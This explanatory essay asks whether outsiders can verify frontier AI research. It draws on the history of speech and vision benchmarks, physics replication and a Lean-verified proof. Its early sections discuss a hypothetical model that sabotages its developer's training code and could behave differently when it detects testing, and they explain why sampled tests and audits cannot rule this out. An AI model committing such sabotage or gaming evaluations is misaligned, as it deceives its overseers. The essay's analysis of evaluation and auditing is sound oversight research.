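# Can Academics Still Check AI Research Now That It Is Industrial Systems Engineering?

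## What it means to check a result, and why large engineered systems make it harder

Independent checking means that people who had no part in producing a scientific result find out whether it holds. Most sciences rely on it because researchers make mistakes, and because those who have put years or money into a finding are badly placed to notice its faults. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now come from a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train them with private data, large computing clusters and big engineering teams. University researchers can use many of these models but mostly cannot build them.

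It is hard to say whether academics can still check AI research, partly because "checking" covers several activities with different requirements. Checking a company's claim that its model does well on an exam takes different work from checking its assurance that the model is safe, and a researcher who lacks the access needed for one may still be able to do the other.

### Five kinds of checking

Reproduction means getting the same result from the original data and code, while replication means testing the same claim with independently built data, code or models. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2020) takes much the same distinction from the US National Academies and warns against relying on reproduction alone, because it tests the computing steps but not the assumptions or the quality of the data: "A flawed result, when reproduced,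 contains the same flaws." Replication is the stronger test, although two teams that share a source of error can agree and both be wrong.

An audit is a systematic check of a system or organisation against a stated standard or claim, by someone who did not build it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of an AI company needs information that the company does not publish. Public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Several contributors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the argument, but their point about missing detail is hard to dispute.

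Flaw-finding is an open search for errors or harms. It succeeds if it confirms one case, but a search that finds nothing proves little. Safety evaluation tests whether a model can cause serious harm, whether it would, and whether the safeguards around it work. The first two questions need separate tests because a model may have a dangerous skill and never use it.

Two invented claims show how far the five activities differ in practice.

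| Kind of check | What the checker needs | "This model scores 90% on a public test" | "This model will not sabotage its developer's work" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The original model, data and code; some computing power | Run the same model on the same questions with the same scoring code | Rerun the company's own sabotage tests on the same version of the model |
| Replication | New data, code or models; skilled staff; sometimes a great deal of computing power | Write new questions of the same kind, or train a new model by the same method | Build new situations that give the model a chance to commit sabotage |
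| Audit | Permission, internal records, interviews with staff, a stated standard | Find out how many attempts the company made and whether the questions leaked into the training data | Find out how the company uses the model and whether the monitoring it describes is running |
| Flaw-finding | Often just a way to send inputs, plus time and ingenuity | Find wrong answers in the official key | Find one case of sabotage |
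| Safety evaluation | The model and its tools, ideally also with its safeguards off; experts in the harm concerned | Hardly applies, unless the test measures a dangerous skill | Ask whether the model could do it, whether it would, and whether anyone would notice |

The 90% claim concerns only a single score on a fixed list of questions. It follows the tradition of the common task method, which organises research around a shared dataset, a fixed score and a neutral scorer. Anyone who can run the model can count the right answers. If the training data contained the questions, however, every reproduction will return 90%, but the score will still be misleading. New questions or a look at the training data might expose the problem.

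The sabotage claim has no list of questions to check it against. Sabotage might mean slipping subtle faults into the code a company uses to train its next model, and the claim covers situations that have not yet arisen, inside a company that outsiders cannot enter. The system may also detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently than it does in normal use.

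### Systems engineering and the room for excuses

In systems engineering, the result depends on many parts (data, hardware, software, staff) working together, and no single idea that fits in a paper would be enough to produce it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, describes what this looks like in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. "Technical debt" is a software engineering term for the extra work that comes later from having moved fast earlier. The paper's best-known figure shows the learning code as a small black box surrounded by vast infrastructure. Sculley and colleagues wrote that machine learning might make up at most 5% of the code in a mature system, and that the other 95% or more might be "glue code", which moves data in and out of general-purpose software packages.

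The parts are also entangled. Sculley and colleagues call this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle, meaning that a change to one input, one learning setting or one rule for selecting data can shift the behaviour of the whole system. They give examples of details that engineers have to track: the system logged one input incorrectly for a few days in September, a second input does not exist before early October, and a third needs different code after the start of November because the logging format changed. A published description of a method would be unlikely to include such details, and a team that rebuilt the system without them could end up with a different system. A university lab also cannot simply build a small version and trust what it finds, because "results found at small scale rarely reflect the reality at full scale".

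Sculley and colleagues argue from experience at one company, and their 5% is a guess at what a mature system might look like, not a count. They were writing about the cost of maintaining prediction systems, years before today's chatbots, and did not discuss outside checks. Still, it seems fair to apply their argument to outside checks, because a paper typically describes the machine learning code, while the result depends on everything around it.

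Large engineered systems worsen an old problem in science, which the sociologist Harry Collins named the experimenter's regress. When scientists disagree about the correct result, they need a competent experiment to establish it, but they can't judge whether an experiment was competent without knowing the correct result. So when a replication fails, the original team can always say, sometimes correctly, that the replication was done badly. A university group that follows a company's published recipe and gets 70% instead of 90% may have refuted the claim, or may have missed a data-cleaning step that nobody wrote down. The more unpublished parts a system has, the more explanations like this are possible, and the harder it is for an outsider to rule them out.

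Physicists have partial remedies. Junk and Lyons describe the "standard candle", a long-established signal that an analysis should find while searching for a new one. If the known signal appears at the expected strength, it is harder for critics to claim that the apparatus was broken. Physicists can also make every decision about the analysis before seeing the result. In 1981 an experiment at Stanford measured the electric charge on small niobium spheres and found fractional charges in 14 of 39 measurements, possible evidence for free quarks, which almost every other search had failed to find. The experimenters had been looking at the possible result while they decided which runs to accept and which corrections to apply. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a random number to each charge and remove it only once those decisions were final, and the experiment published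 no further results.

Both remedies carry over to AI. A replicating team can first reproduce an undisputed result with the same equipment and staff it will use for the disputed one. If the company cooperates, the team and the company can also agree beforehand on what would count as failure.

### What outsiders can get hold of

How much an outsider can rule out depends on what they can access. Anyone who has a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run, alter and inspect it. Training a model from scratch requires the chips, electricity and money to supply its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training.

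Most outsiders use the leading models through an API, a paid online connection that lets them send inputs and see only the outputs. This is called black-box access. White-box access also includes the weights and the model's internal activity, so a researcher can trace what happens inside the model, or train it further and observe what changes. Open-weight models give everyone white-box access, but often without the training data or code. Fully open models also include the training data and code.

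Researchers with API access can find many of a model's flaws and rerun public tests, as long as the company doesn't change the model in the meantime. Access to the weights removes that risk because the version is fixed. Researchers can't confirm whether test questions leaked into the training data with either kind of access, because that requires searching the data.

Even the weights leave out much of what matters for the sabotage claim, such as which permissions the company gives the model and who reads the alarms. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so someone who tests a model in isolation can draw the wrong conclusion about the whole system. They want auditors to interview staff and to see training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. Companies that grant access to non-public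 information today typically do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. One form of deeper access is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works on the company's premises with access to internal systems.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, these points suggest an argument:

1. The engineering demands of modern AI moved the leading work into companies.
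2. Academics therefore cannot repeat that work.
3. Because they cannot repeat it, they cannot find its flaws.
4. Independent safety evaluation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, therefore depends on what companies allow.

Each step in this argument can fail separately. The work may have moved to industry for reasons other than the cost of engineering, such as salaries or data ownership, in which case cheaper engineering would not bring it back. Academics may be able to repeat much of it if companies publish weights or if someone reconstructs the recipe at lower cost. The inference from "cannot repeat" to "cannot find flaws" looks the weakest in principle, because finding flaws has never required rebuilding the system; a driver can report failing brakes without knowing how to build a car. A law could also compel companies to give access for safety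 evaluation when they would prefer to refuse.

The conclusion might be true even if an earlier step is false. For example, academics might find plenty of flaws through APIs but still need permission to examine a model that a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues expect that companies may keep some dangerous systems internal.

The chain rests on the assumption that outsiders cannot check a sufficiently large and expensive project. The Large Hadron Collider casts doubt on that assumption.

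### A machine that nobody can rebuild

The Large Hadron Collider, at the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, smashes protons together in a ring 27 kilometres in circumference. No outside group will build a second one to check its results, so replication is part of the design. Two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, sit on the same ring, and a separate collaboration of more than 3,000 physicists runs each one. The collaborations have been rivals from the start. According to CERN's *ATLAS and CMS celebrate their 25th anniversaries*, each submitted its own letter of intent on 1 October 1992. Twenty years later, both announced the discovery of the Higgs boson at the same time, from data sets of similar size.

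The detectors deliberately use different designs. Junk and Lyons explain that physicists prefer studying the same physics with different technologies to exact duplication, because a weakness in one design may not recur in the other. Members of rival collaborations also often referee each other's papers, and referees sometimes find problems that thousands of authors missed.

So even a very large experiment can be replicated if somebody pays for a second detector. But the people who replicate it are hardly outsiders. Junk and Lyons list three obstacles for a physicist who belongs to neither collaboration. The data need expert explanation, some processing steps are so cumbersome that the collaborations themselves usually do them only once, and a reanalysis without the collaboration's internal review can easily go wrong.

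Rival AI companies could, up to a point, check each other's claims about methods as ATLAS and CMS do. If one company reports that a training technique works, another has the staff and machines to try it. This doesn't work for claims about a particular model. ATLAS and CMS observe the same nature, and any muon will do as well as any other, but two companies' models are different objects. If Google found that its own model does not sabotage anything, nobody would learn from this whether OpenAI's does. The equivalent of a second detector would be a second team examining the same model, and the developer decides whether to give that team access.

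### A proof from a private system

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights or training data, and nobody is going to read 17 million lines, but outsiders settled whether the proof was correct in about a day.

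They could do so because the proof was formal. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The check is the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof. On 21 November, Lean's developers and users certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They had confirmed that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, states the hypothesis correctly and that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. They had also confirmed that the code compiles, which dozens of people had reported by then, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

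Checking the proof took modest computing resources. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded one independent program working through the full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in about 28 minutes on 80. The fastest check needs roughly 50 gigabytes of memory, which a university can provide. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* a separate check that finished with no errors the day after the release, and published the scripts. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This does not make the checks circular, because the verdicts come from the checking programs, which anyone can run without Claude.

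A checking program can have bugs too, so the regress could return here. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's core checker and in others, after AI models became very good at finding them. The Lean community responded by writing more checkers, 36 by December, in the hope that a bug in one would be absent from another. Breitner went further and wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This is about as close as anyone has come to escaping Collins's regress, because outsiders can examine whether the test works without already knowing the right answer.

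Even so, the certificate covers only the statement somebody wrote down. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers. In October OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code attached, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Hardware can also make checkers dependent on a company again. When Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

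Understanding a result is a separate task from checking it. Rubinstein's draft guide to the Riemann proof is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright in human-readable form.

### Why a safety claim has no such certificate

In the Riemann case, outsiders could ignore how the proof was produced because the published files contain everything needed to judge whether it is correct. No such set of files exists for the claim "this model will not sabotage its developer's work", and it is an open question whether one could.

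The first difficulty is stating the claim formally. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis in a couple of lines, but sabotage has no comparable definition, and it is hard to see what one would look like, because an honest mistake and a deliberate fault can be the same line of code. Even mathematicians find it laborious to make sure that a formal statement means what they intend. According to Xena, a current attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

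A model is also harder to check than a proof. The Lean checks ran on an inert export of the proof, and a proof checker goes through every step. A model's actions depend on its inputs, its tools and the software around it (the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues describe), and testers can only sample them. Suppose testers watch 3,000 independent runs and see no sabotage. With no events in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, so sabotage could still occur in up to one run in a thousand. A company that ran the model a million times a day could not rule out 1,000 acts of sabotage daily. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real work, which may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness. More runs are well worth doing because they would lower the limit, but no number of them would prove that the model will not commit sabotage.

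A correct proof also stays correct, whereas Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, and describe the lowest as the peak of current practice. An outsider today can therefore judge the sabotage claim only as of a particular date, and must rely in part on what the company chose to disclose.

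## How speech recognition research came to depend on industry

Companies have worked on speech recognition, the task of turning spoken words into text, from the start, which makes it an awkward test of the claim that engineering moved AI research into companies. One of the first working recognisers came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Davis, Biddulph and Balashek, 1952) describes a circuit that recognised telephone-quality digits with 97 to 99% accuracy for a single speaker. For anyone else, the engineers first had to analyse the person's speech and adjust the circuit.

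Outsiders could do little to check such a figure without shared recordings. A laboratory that built the same circuit, tuned it to a different voice and got 90% could not have told whether the Bell Labs figure was too high or its own tuning was poor.

### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the development of the first communications satellite, attacked the whole field in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* called "Whither Speech Recognition?". A committee he led had similarly attacked machine translation in a 1966 report, after which American research on the subject more or less stopped for over a decade, as Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*.

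In his letter, Pierce argued that general-purpose speech recognition was far away. He thought that people don't hear every word but guess most of them from what they know, so a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, which reuses Pierce's title, summarises his example of a noisy train, where native English speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot. General-purpose recognisers now exist, although arguably because they have learned a great deal of the knowledge that Pierce said they would need.

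"Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous," Pierce wrote in the abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces in a set of slides. According to Pierce, the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." He also accused the field of using glamour and deceit to attract money. Defenders could argue that speech recognition would be useful because people talk several times faster than they type. The complaint about obscure results was harder to rebut, because computer science did not yet have an agreed standard for a good experiment.

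Furui writes that Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it several years later under a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) kept funding such work until the mid-1970s, then paused for ten years.

### How the common task method worked

DARPA returned to speech research in about 1986. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, credits the programme manager Charles Wayne with the common task method, which could withstand Pierce's accusation. According to the abstract of a 2011 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the method began "as an attempt to ensure against fraud".

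The neutral scorer was the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987), written by the tests' organiser, describes the first round. The electronics company Texas Instruments recorded people reading sentences about naval operations, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The Bureau gave much of this material to the two competitors, Carnegie Mellon University and the contractor BBN, to develop their systems. It kept some back and chose 100 test sentences from ten speakers for systems meant to understand anybody. It chose another 100 from four speakers for systems that learned one person's voice. The competitors received these recordings in the last week of February, a few weeks before they were due to report.

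The Bureau also had three people visit both sites and read sentences aloud into the same model of microphone used for the original recordings. These visits directly tested the demonstrations that had annoyed Pierce. In half an hour the systems processed only three to five of a visitor's 30 sentences, and they processed the rest later. They did about as well on the visitors as on the recorded speakers, but worse than on some of the practised speakers the laboratories used for demonstrations.

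This first round had flaws. The rules forbade tuning a system on the test sentences, but they allowed so many exceptions for comparing different methods that Pallett conceded they amounted to training on the test material. Some teams' grammars, the rules about which words may follow which, drew on the full list of sentences, including those in the test. Test questions leaking into training data, now a standard worry about chatbots, was therefore a problem from the method's first round. Each site also used its own scoring software. BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words, while the official list counted it as one.

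By the third round the Bureau had fixed several of the flaws. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) describes a standard scoring program, a larger test of 300 sentences, and recordings kept unseen for later rounds. Researchers also noticed that eight of the twelve test speakers appeared in a set of recordings that teams might use for training. They agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers, so that systems meant to recognize unfamiliar speakers would not be trained on the people in the test.

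### Word error rate

The scoring program compares a system's output with a correct transcript, called the reference, and finds the cheapest way to line up the two. It then counts the substitutions (*S*), where the system put a wrong word in place of the right one, the deletions (*D*), where it missed a word, and the insertions (*I*), where it added one. With *N* words in the reference, the word error rate is

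(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Take the invented sentence "list all the ships in the gulf now", which has eight words:

| Reference | list | all | the | ships | in | the | gulf | – | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | list | all | – | ships | in | the | golf | right | now |
| Error | | | deletion | | | | substitution | insertion | |

Three errors over eight words give a word error rate of 37.5%. The system got six of the eight words right, so a team that reported only "75% correct" would not have counted the inserted word as an error. A system that inserts enough extra words can have a word error rate above 100%.

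Pallett told the competitors about one of the measure's faults. When a system gets most words wrong, the alignment with the lowest penalty pairs unrelated words and counts them as substitutions. Hunt, a researcher, had simulated a very poor recogniser that missed 26.9% of words, but the alignment method gave a figure of 0.16%. The score was more reliable for usable systems. For one as good as the best of 1987, the estimates of insertions and deletions were each off by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

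### Why this made results checkable

In *50 Years of Data Science*, David Donoho (2017), a statistician at Stanford, calls the neutral scorer a referee. Donoho follows Liberman's history closely but emphasizes machine translation, where IBM researchers made progress with a digital copy of the Canadian parliament's bilingual records. Cieri and colleagues, including Liberman, begin their history with speech in 1986. The difference hardly affects the argument about checking.

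The referee doesn't need to understand or rebuild a system, which removes much of the experimenter's regress. A team that does badly can't blame the voices or the microphone, because every competitor had the same ones. But the referee can confirm only the score, not why a system works. DARPA's programmes therefore required teams to describe what they had changed and how much each change had helped. Rivals then tried the same changes in their own systems on the same recordings, which is close to replication.

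The checking was also public, and companies' errors went into the same log as everyone else's. NIST (2000) posted the results of a test on telephone conversations on 5 April of that year. The next day it relabelled BBN's entry "bbn1-bug" because a bug had turned up. By 11 April, BBN and AT&T had submitted corrected runs, and NIST had recalculated a combined result that depended on them.

Liberman observed that error rates under this regime fell by a roughly fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements. For example, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported a lowest word error rate of 13.5% on American news broadcasts, compared with 16.2% the year before. Researchers who had complained about being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour. Donoho argues that machine learning has succeeded essentially in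 those fields that adopted the method. He may be right, but he argues from successes, and the claim would need a comparison with fields that received similar money and attention but had no referee.

Some researchers thought that small improvements were the problem. *Speech Recognition Technology*, a 1995 critique, argues that machines were still far from human performance and that only a revolution in thinking would get them there. It also argues that the field should spend more on basic research and less on selling a deficient technology too early. Researchers who all try to improve a fixed score can end up doing the wrong work, even if the score is fully checkable.

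### Shared data and shared software

The method depended on someone supplying the recordings. At first the Bureau mailed them on magnetic tapes, which were often unreadable, according to *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST*. Cost was a bigger worry. In 1993 Liberman and the speech researcher John Godfrey wrote that even the largest companies could not easily afford enough data, and that researchers in universities and smaller companies "risk being frozen out of the process almost entirely".

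By then DARPA had funded a remedy, the Linguistic Data Consortium, which the University of Pennsylvania began hosting in 1992. Members pay an annual fee and keep access to every collection released that year. The consortium now offers more than 900 collections in 107 languages and dialects. For about two decades, it gave university groups much the same training recordings as corporate ones, at least for the standard tests.

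Researchers also needed software. Most recognisers of the period used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states, roughly pieces of speech sounds, and infer the most likely sequence from the audio. Writing a recogniser from scratch took years. According to Cambridge University's *HTK History*, Steve Young wrote the Hidden Markov Model Toolkit (HTK) there in 1989. Cambridge sold it to academic sites for £450, and from 1993 a company called Entropic sold it at a much higher price. Microsoft bought Entropic in November 1999, and Microsoft (2000) announced the following September that developers could download HTK from Cambridge for free.

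So even the universities' standard tool belonged to a company, and it became free because that company decided to license it back. Universities didn't share everything either. Cambridge University said outsiders could not build its competition system with the free version, because the internal version had extra functions. Later releases added several of these functions.

Kaldi, the toolkit that succeeded HTK, was more open. It grew out of a 2009 workshop at Johns Hopkins University, where the participants still relied on HTK. Vesely notes in *The project Kaldi* (2019) that its main author, Daniel Povey, started writing the code while at Microsoft, and that volunteers from several countries paid their own way to workshops in Brno to develop it. Povey told Speech Technology Magazine that Kaldi was unusual because it came with sample scripts for commonly available datasets and allowed commercial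 use. A student with Kaldi and a licence for the recordings could reproduce a result in the strict sense by running the published recipe from raw audio to final score.

### Deep networks and private recordings

The next big advance began at the University of Toronto. Geoffrey Hinton and his students showed on a small public dataset that deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable numbers, could beat the established way of matching slices of audio to speech sounds. Some of the students then took the idea to companies as interns. This led to *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint paper by researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

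Their comparison mixes results that outsiders could repeat with results that they could not. The Switchboard collection, recorded telephone conversations between strangers, was available from the Linguistic Data Consortium. Trained on 309 hours of it, the new method cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, and the old method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well. Anyone with the recordings could test that claim, and Kaldi's developers soon added deep networks of their own. For Google's voice input service, the paper reports an error rate of 12.3% after training on 5,870 hours of speech, against 16.0% for an older system trained on even more. The public results pointed the same way, which gave readers good reason to believe Google's. But the speech came from Google's users, so outsiders could no longer check the largest experiment by repeating it.

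### The human parity claims

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard. In the final version of *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported a word error rate of 5.8%, against 5.9% for the professionals. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the machine's error rate was 11.0% and the professionals' was 11.3%.

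The following March, IBM disputed the human error rates. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported a 5.5% error rate for IBM's system, lower than Microsoft's. But IBM had also commissioned more careful human transcripts, with several transcribers and an extra quality check, and the best transcriber made errors on 5.1% of words on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. By that standard, neither company had reached parity. In August, Microsoft reported 5.1% on Switchboard.

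The disagreement was over the human scores, and nobody seriously disputed the machines' scores. Both companies used the recordings from the 2000 NIST test in which BBN's bug had turned up, and researchers had long been able to get these from the Linguistic Data Consortium. Microsoft had put the recordings through its ordinary commercial transcription process, while IBM had asked for extra care, and no independent body had set in advance how hard the human transcribers should try. On CallHome the two human baselines differ by 4.5 percentage points, far more than the two companies' machines do.

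The Switchboard test was also no longer a good measure. IBM's researchers pointed out that 36 of its 40 test speakers also appeared in the training data. DARPA's researchers had taken care to remove this kind of overlap in 1988. The overlap helps explain why the machines scored so much better on Switchboard than on CallHome.

A low error rate on one set of calls may be a poor measure of a system's usefulness. The magazine of AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gives the example of a system with a 15% word error rate that serves its users well because the wrong words don't matter to their task. It recommends asking of any parity claim how closely the test resembles real use, and whether the score measures what matters. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, warn that chasing record scores can lead to claims of superhuman performance and unrealistic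 expectations, and that it displaces the mix of cooperation and competition that the DARPA programmes had relied on.

### Whisper and the systems of 2025–26

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, by Radford, Kim and colleagues, describes training it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. That is more than a thousand times the size of one of the Linguistic Data Consortium's recent collections, which has about 500 hours in five languages and which the Consortium listed in 2022 as evidence of the breadth of its work. The two are not quite comparable, because the Consortium paid people to transcribe speech carefully, while OpenAI used transcripts it found online and filtered out the worst.

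The quantity of training data mattered, but a single benchmark would have hidden its effect. On LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, Whisper had a 2.7% error rate, the same as an earlier model trained on LibriSpeech itself. On other test sets, Whisper made an average of 55% fewer errors than that model.

OpenAI published Whisper's weights but not its training data or training code, so anyone can repeat its scores but outsiders cannot search the training data for test sentences. OpenAI's researchers say they removed overlapping transcripts for the one test set they considered most at risk, but outsiders cannot verify this. University groups have since tried to rebuild Whisper from public data. Using little more than recordings, outsiders have also found that commercial recognisers' error rates differ by speakers' race and that Whisper's transcripts contain sentences nobody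 said.

By 2025, companies were building nearly all the leading recognisers, including those with published weights. In mid-2025, models from Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft held the top places on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, with average word error rates of around 6% across eight English test sets. In November, Meta released a family of models that covers more than 1,600 languages. OpenAI and Google also build speech into their general-purpose assistants, whose weights they don't publish. Universities remain involved, often as partners, but companies now decide whether the largest shared collections of speech grow. Nvidia, for instance, worked with Carnegie Mellon and an Italian research institute on a public collection of about a million hours of speech in European languages, which is larger than Whisper's training set.

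### Did engineering drive the change?

Companies did much of the leading speech recognition research in 1952 and again in 1987, so the argument should not begin by saying that this work moved into companies in the 2010s. Universities lost equal access to training data, so they could no longer repeat the largest experiments, but the tests, the scoring rules and much of the software stayed public.

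The documents are good evidence of the order of events and what people shared at each stage. They also record some motives, such as DARPA's wish for protection against fraud. They are much weaker evidence of causes, because funding changed at the same time as the engineering. In 2017, industry fully funded an annual summer workshop for the first time. The workshop was in the tradition of the one that had produced Kaldi. Government agencies had once been the main customers for speech research, but by then companies with consumer products could outspend them.

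In 1992 public money solved a shortage of data that experts thought even the largest companies could not afford to solve alone. If an agency had paid for a collection a thousand times larger in the 2010s, universities might have kept up with Google and OpenAI. They might still have fallen behind because they lacked computing power or because their best students left for higher salaries. The history of one field is not enough to determine which would have happened.

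## How vision and language research moved into companies

Computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, comes closer to being a university field that moved into industry than speech recognition, which companies worked on from the start. In the autumn of 2012, a professor and two students at the University of Toronto had the best image classifier in the world, and by the following March they had sold their company to Google. Research on written language was always more of a mix of university and company work.

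To repeat a result in either field, outsiders need the training data, enough computing power, the code or the trained model, and a description of the method. They lost access to the data first and to the description last.

### Translation and two trillion words

Around 1990, IBM researchers developed a statistical translation method that learned from existing translations, such as the Canadian parliament's, instead of using hand-written grammar rules. They published the method, so other groups could use it too.

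A system of this kind considers many possible translations and needs a way to pick the one that reads most naturally. It uses a language model for this, which at the time mostly meant a table of how often each short run of words occurs. Google could count more text than any university. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained such models on up to two trillion words, using a rule so crude that they named it "Stupid Backoff". To score the word "gulf" after "ships in the", the model divides one count by another:

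count("ships in the gulf") / count("ships in the")

If the four-word run never occurs in the text, the model drops the first word, does the same division for "in the gulf", and multiplies the answer by 0.4 as a penalty. It keeps dropping words until it finds a match. The scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't true probabilities, but with enough text they work nearly as well as those from much more careful methods.

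A student could program this rule in an afternoon, but would not have two trillion words or the machines to count them. Google's Jeff Dean explained part of the difficulty in a lecture, *A Behind-the-Scenes Tour*. His list of things that had broken long-distance network links includes wild dogs, dead horses and drunken hunters. Servers fail too. If a server runs for 1,000 days before it fails, a company with 10,000 servers should expect to lose ten a day, and its software has to keep working when they fail.

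In 2006 Franz and Brants announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that Google would release counts of word sequences from a trillion words of text. The release left out sequences that appeared fewer than 40 times and did not include the pages the counts came from. The translation researchers also applied for a patent on their method, and the US patent office published the application as *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Dean and colleagues, 2008). A patent application has to describe the invention, so Google was trying to protect the method without keeping it secret.

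### ImageNet and AlexNet

Vision researchers had better public data. Fei-Fei Li's group, first at Princeton and later at Stanford, built ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million images that online workers labelled by hand, in about 22,000 categories. From 2010 an annual contest used part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and another 150,000 images for testing. After the first year the organisers kept the test labels secret, so the contest worked much like DARPA's speech tests.

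The 2012 winner is now known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, one of the two students. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The contest let each system give five guesses per image and counted an error if none was right. A variant of the network had an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up's was 26.2%.

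Training the network took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The network was too big for the memory of one card, so the researchers put half on each and connected the halves only at certain layers. The engineering was serious, but two students and their supervisor could do it. They published their code, and they pointed readers to the files that exactly specified one smaller network they had no room to describe.

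So in 2012 a university could obtain all four ingredients of the leading result in vision, but the paper contains a hint of why this would not last. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their experiments suggested they could improve the results simply by waiting for faster graphics processors and bigger datasets. Companies had the money for the processors and were already collecting the data.

### Google buys three people

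*The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) describes how Geoffrey Hinton sold DNNresearch, a company with three employees and no products. The Chinese company Baidu had offered $12 million to hire Hinton and his two students for a few years. Hinton realised that technology companies would pay far more to buy a company than to hire a few academics, so he founded one. In December 2012 he auctioned it by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and a small London start-up called DeepMind took part. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google, although the price was still rising, because he cared more about finding the right home for the research than about getting the highest price.

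Anyone could read the AlexNet paper and download the code, so Google was paying for people who might know what to do next. Hinton said that at Google he would get to see what very large-scale computation could do, according to the news report *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013).

Hinton did not leave academia altogether. The University of Toronto's press release, *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), says that he would divide his time between the university and the company, and that the deal would support his graduate students while protecting their academic freedom. It also mentions an earlier $600,000 gift from Google to his group. *Google acquires U of T start-up* (2013), in the student newspaper The Varsity, repeats Hinton's assurance that he and his students could "publish whenever and whatever we like".

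The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, summarising a study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, treats the sale as the beginning of a broader shift from universities to large technology firms. "Beginning" is a little strong, since the study found that 48% of these researchers already worked in industry in 2001. But the sale is a good marker of the shift in deep learning, and its terms matter here because some of the field's leading researchers had moved into a company and expected to go on publishing.

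### Published methods, private data

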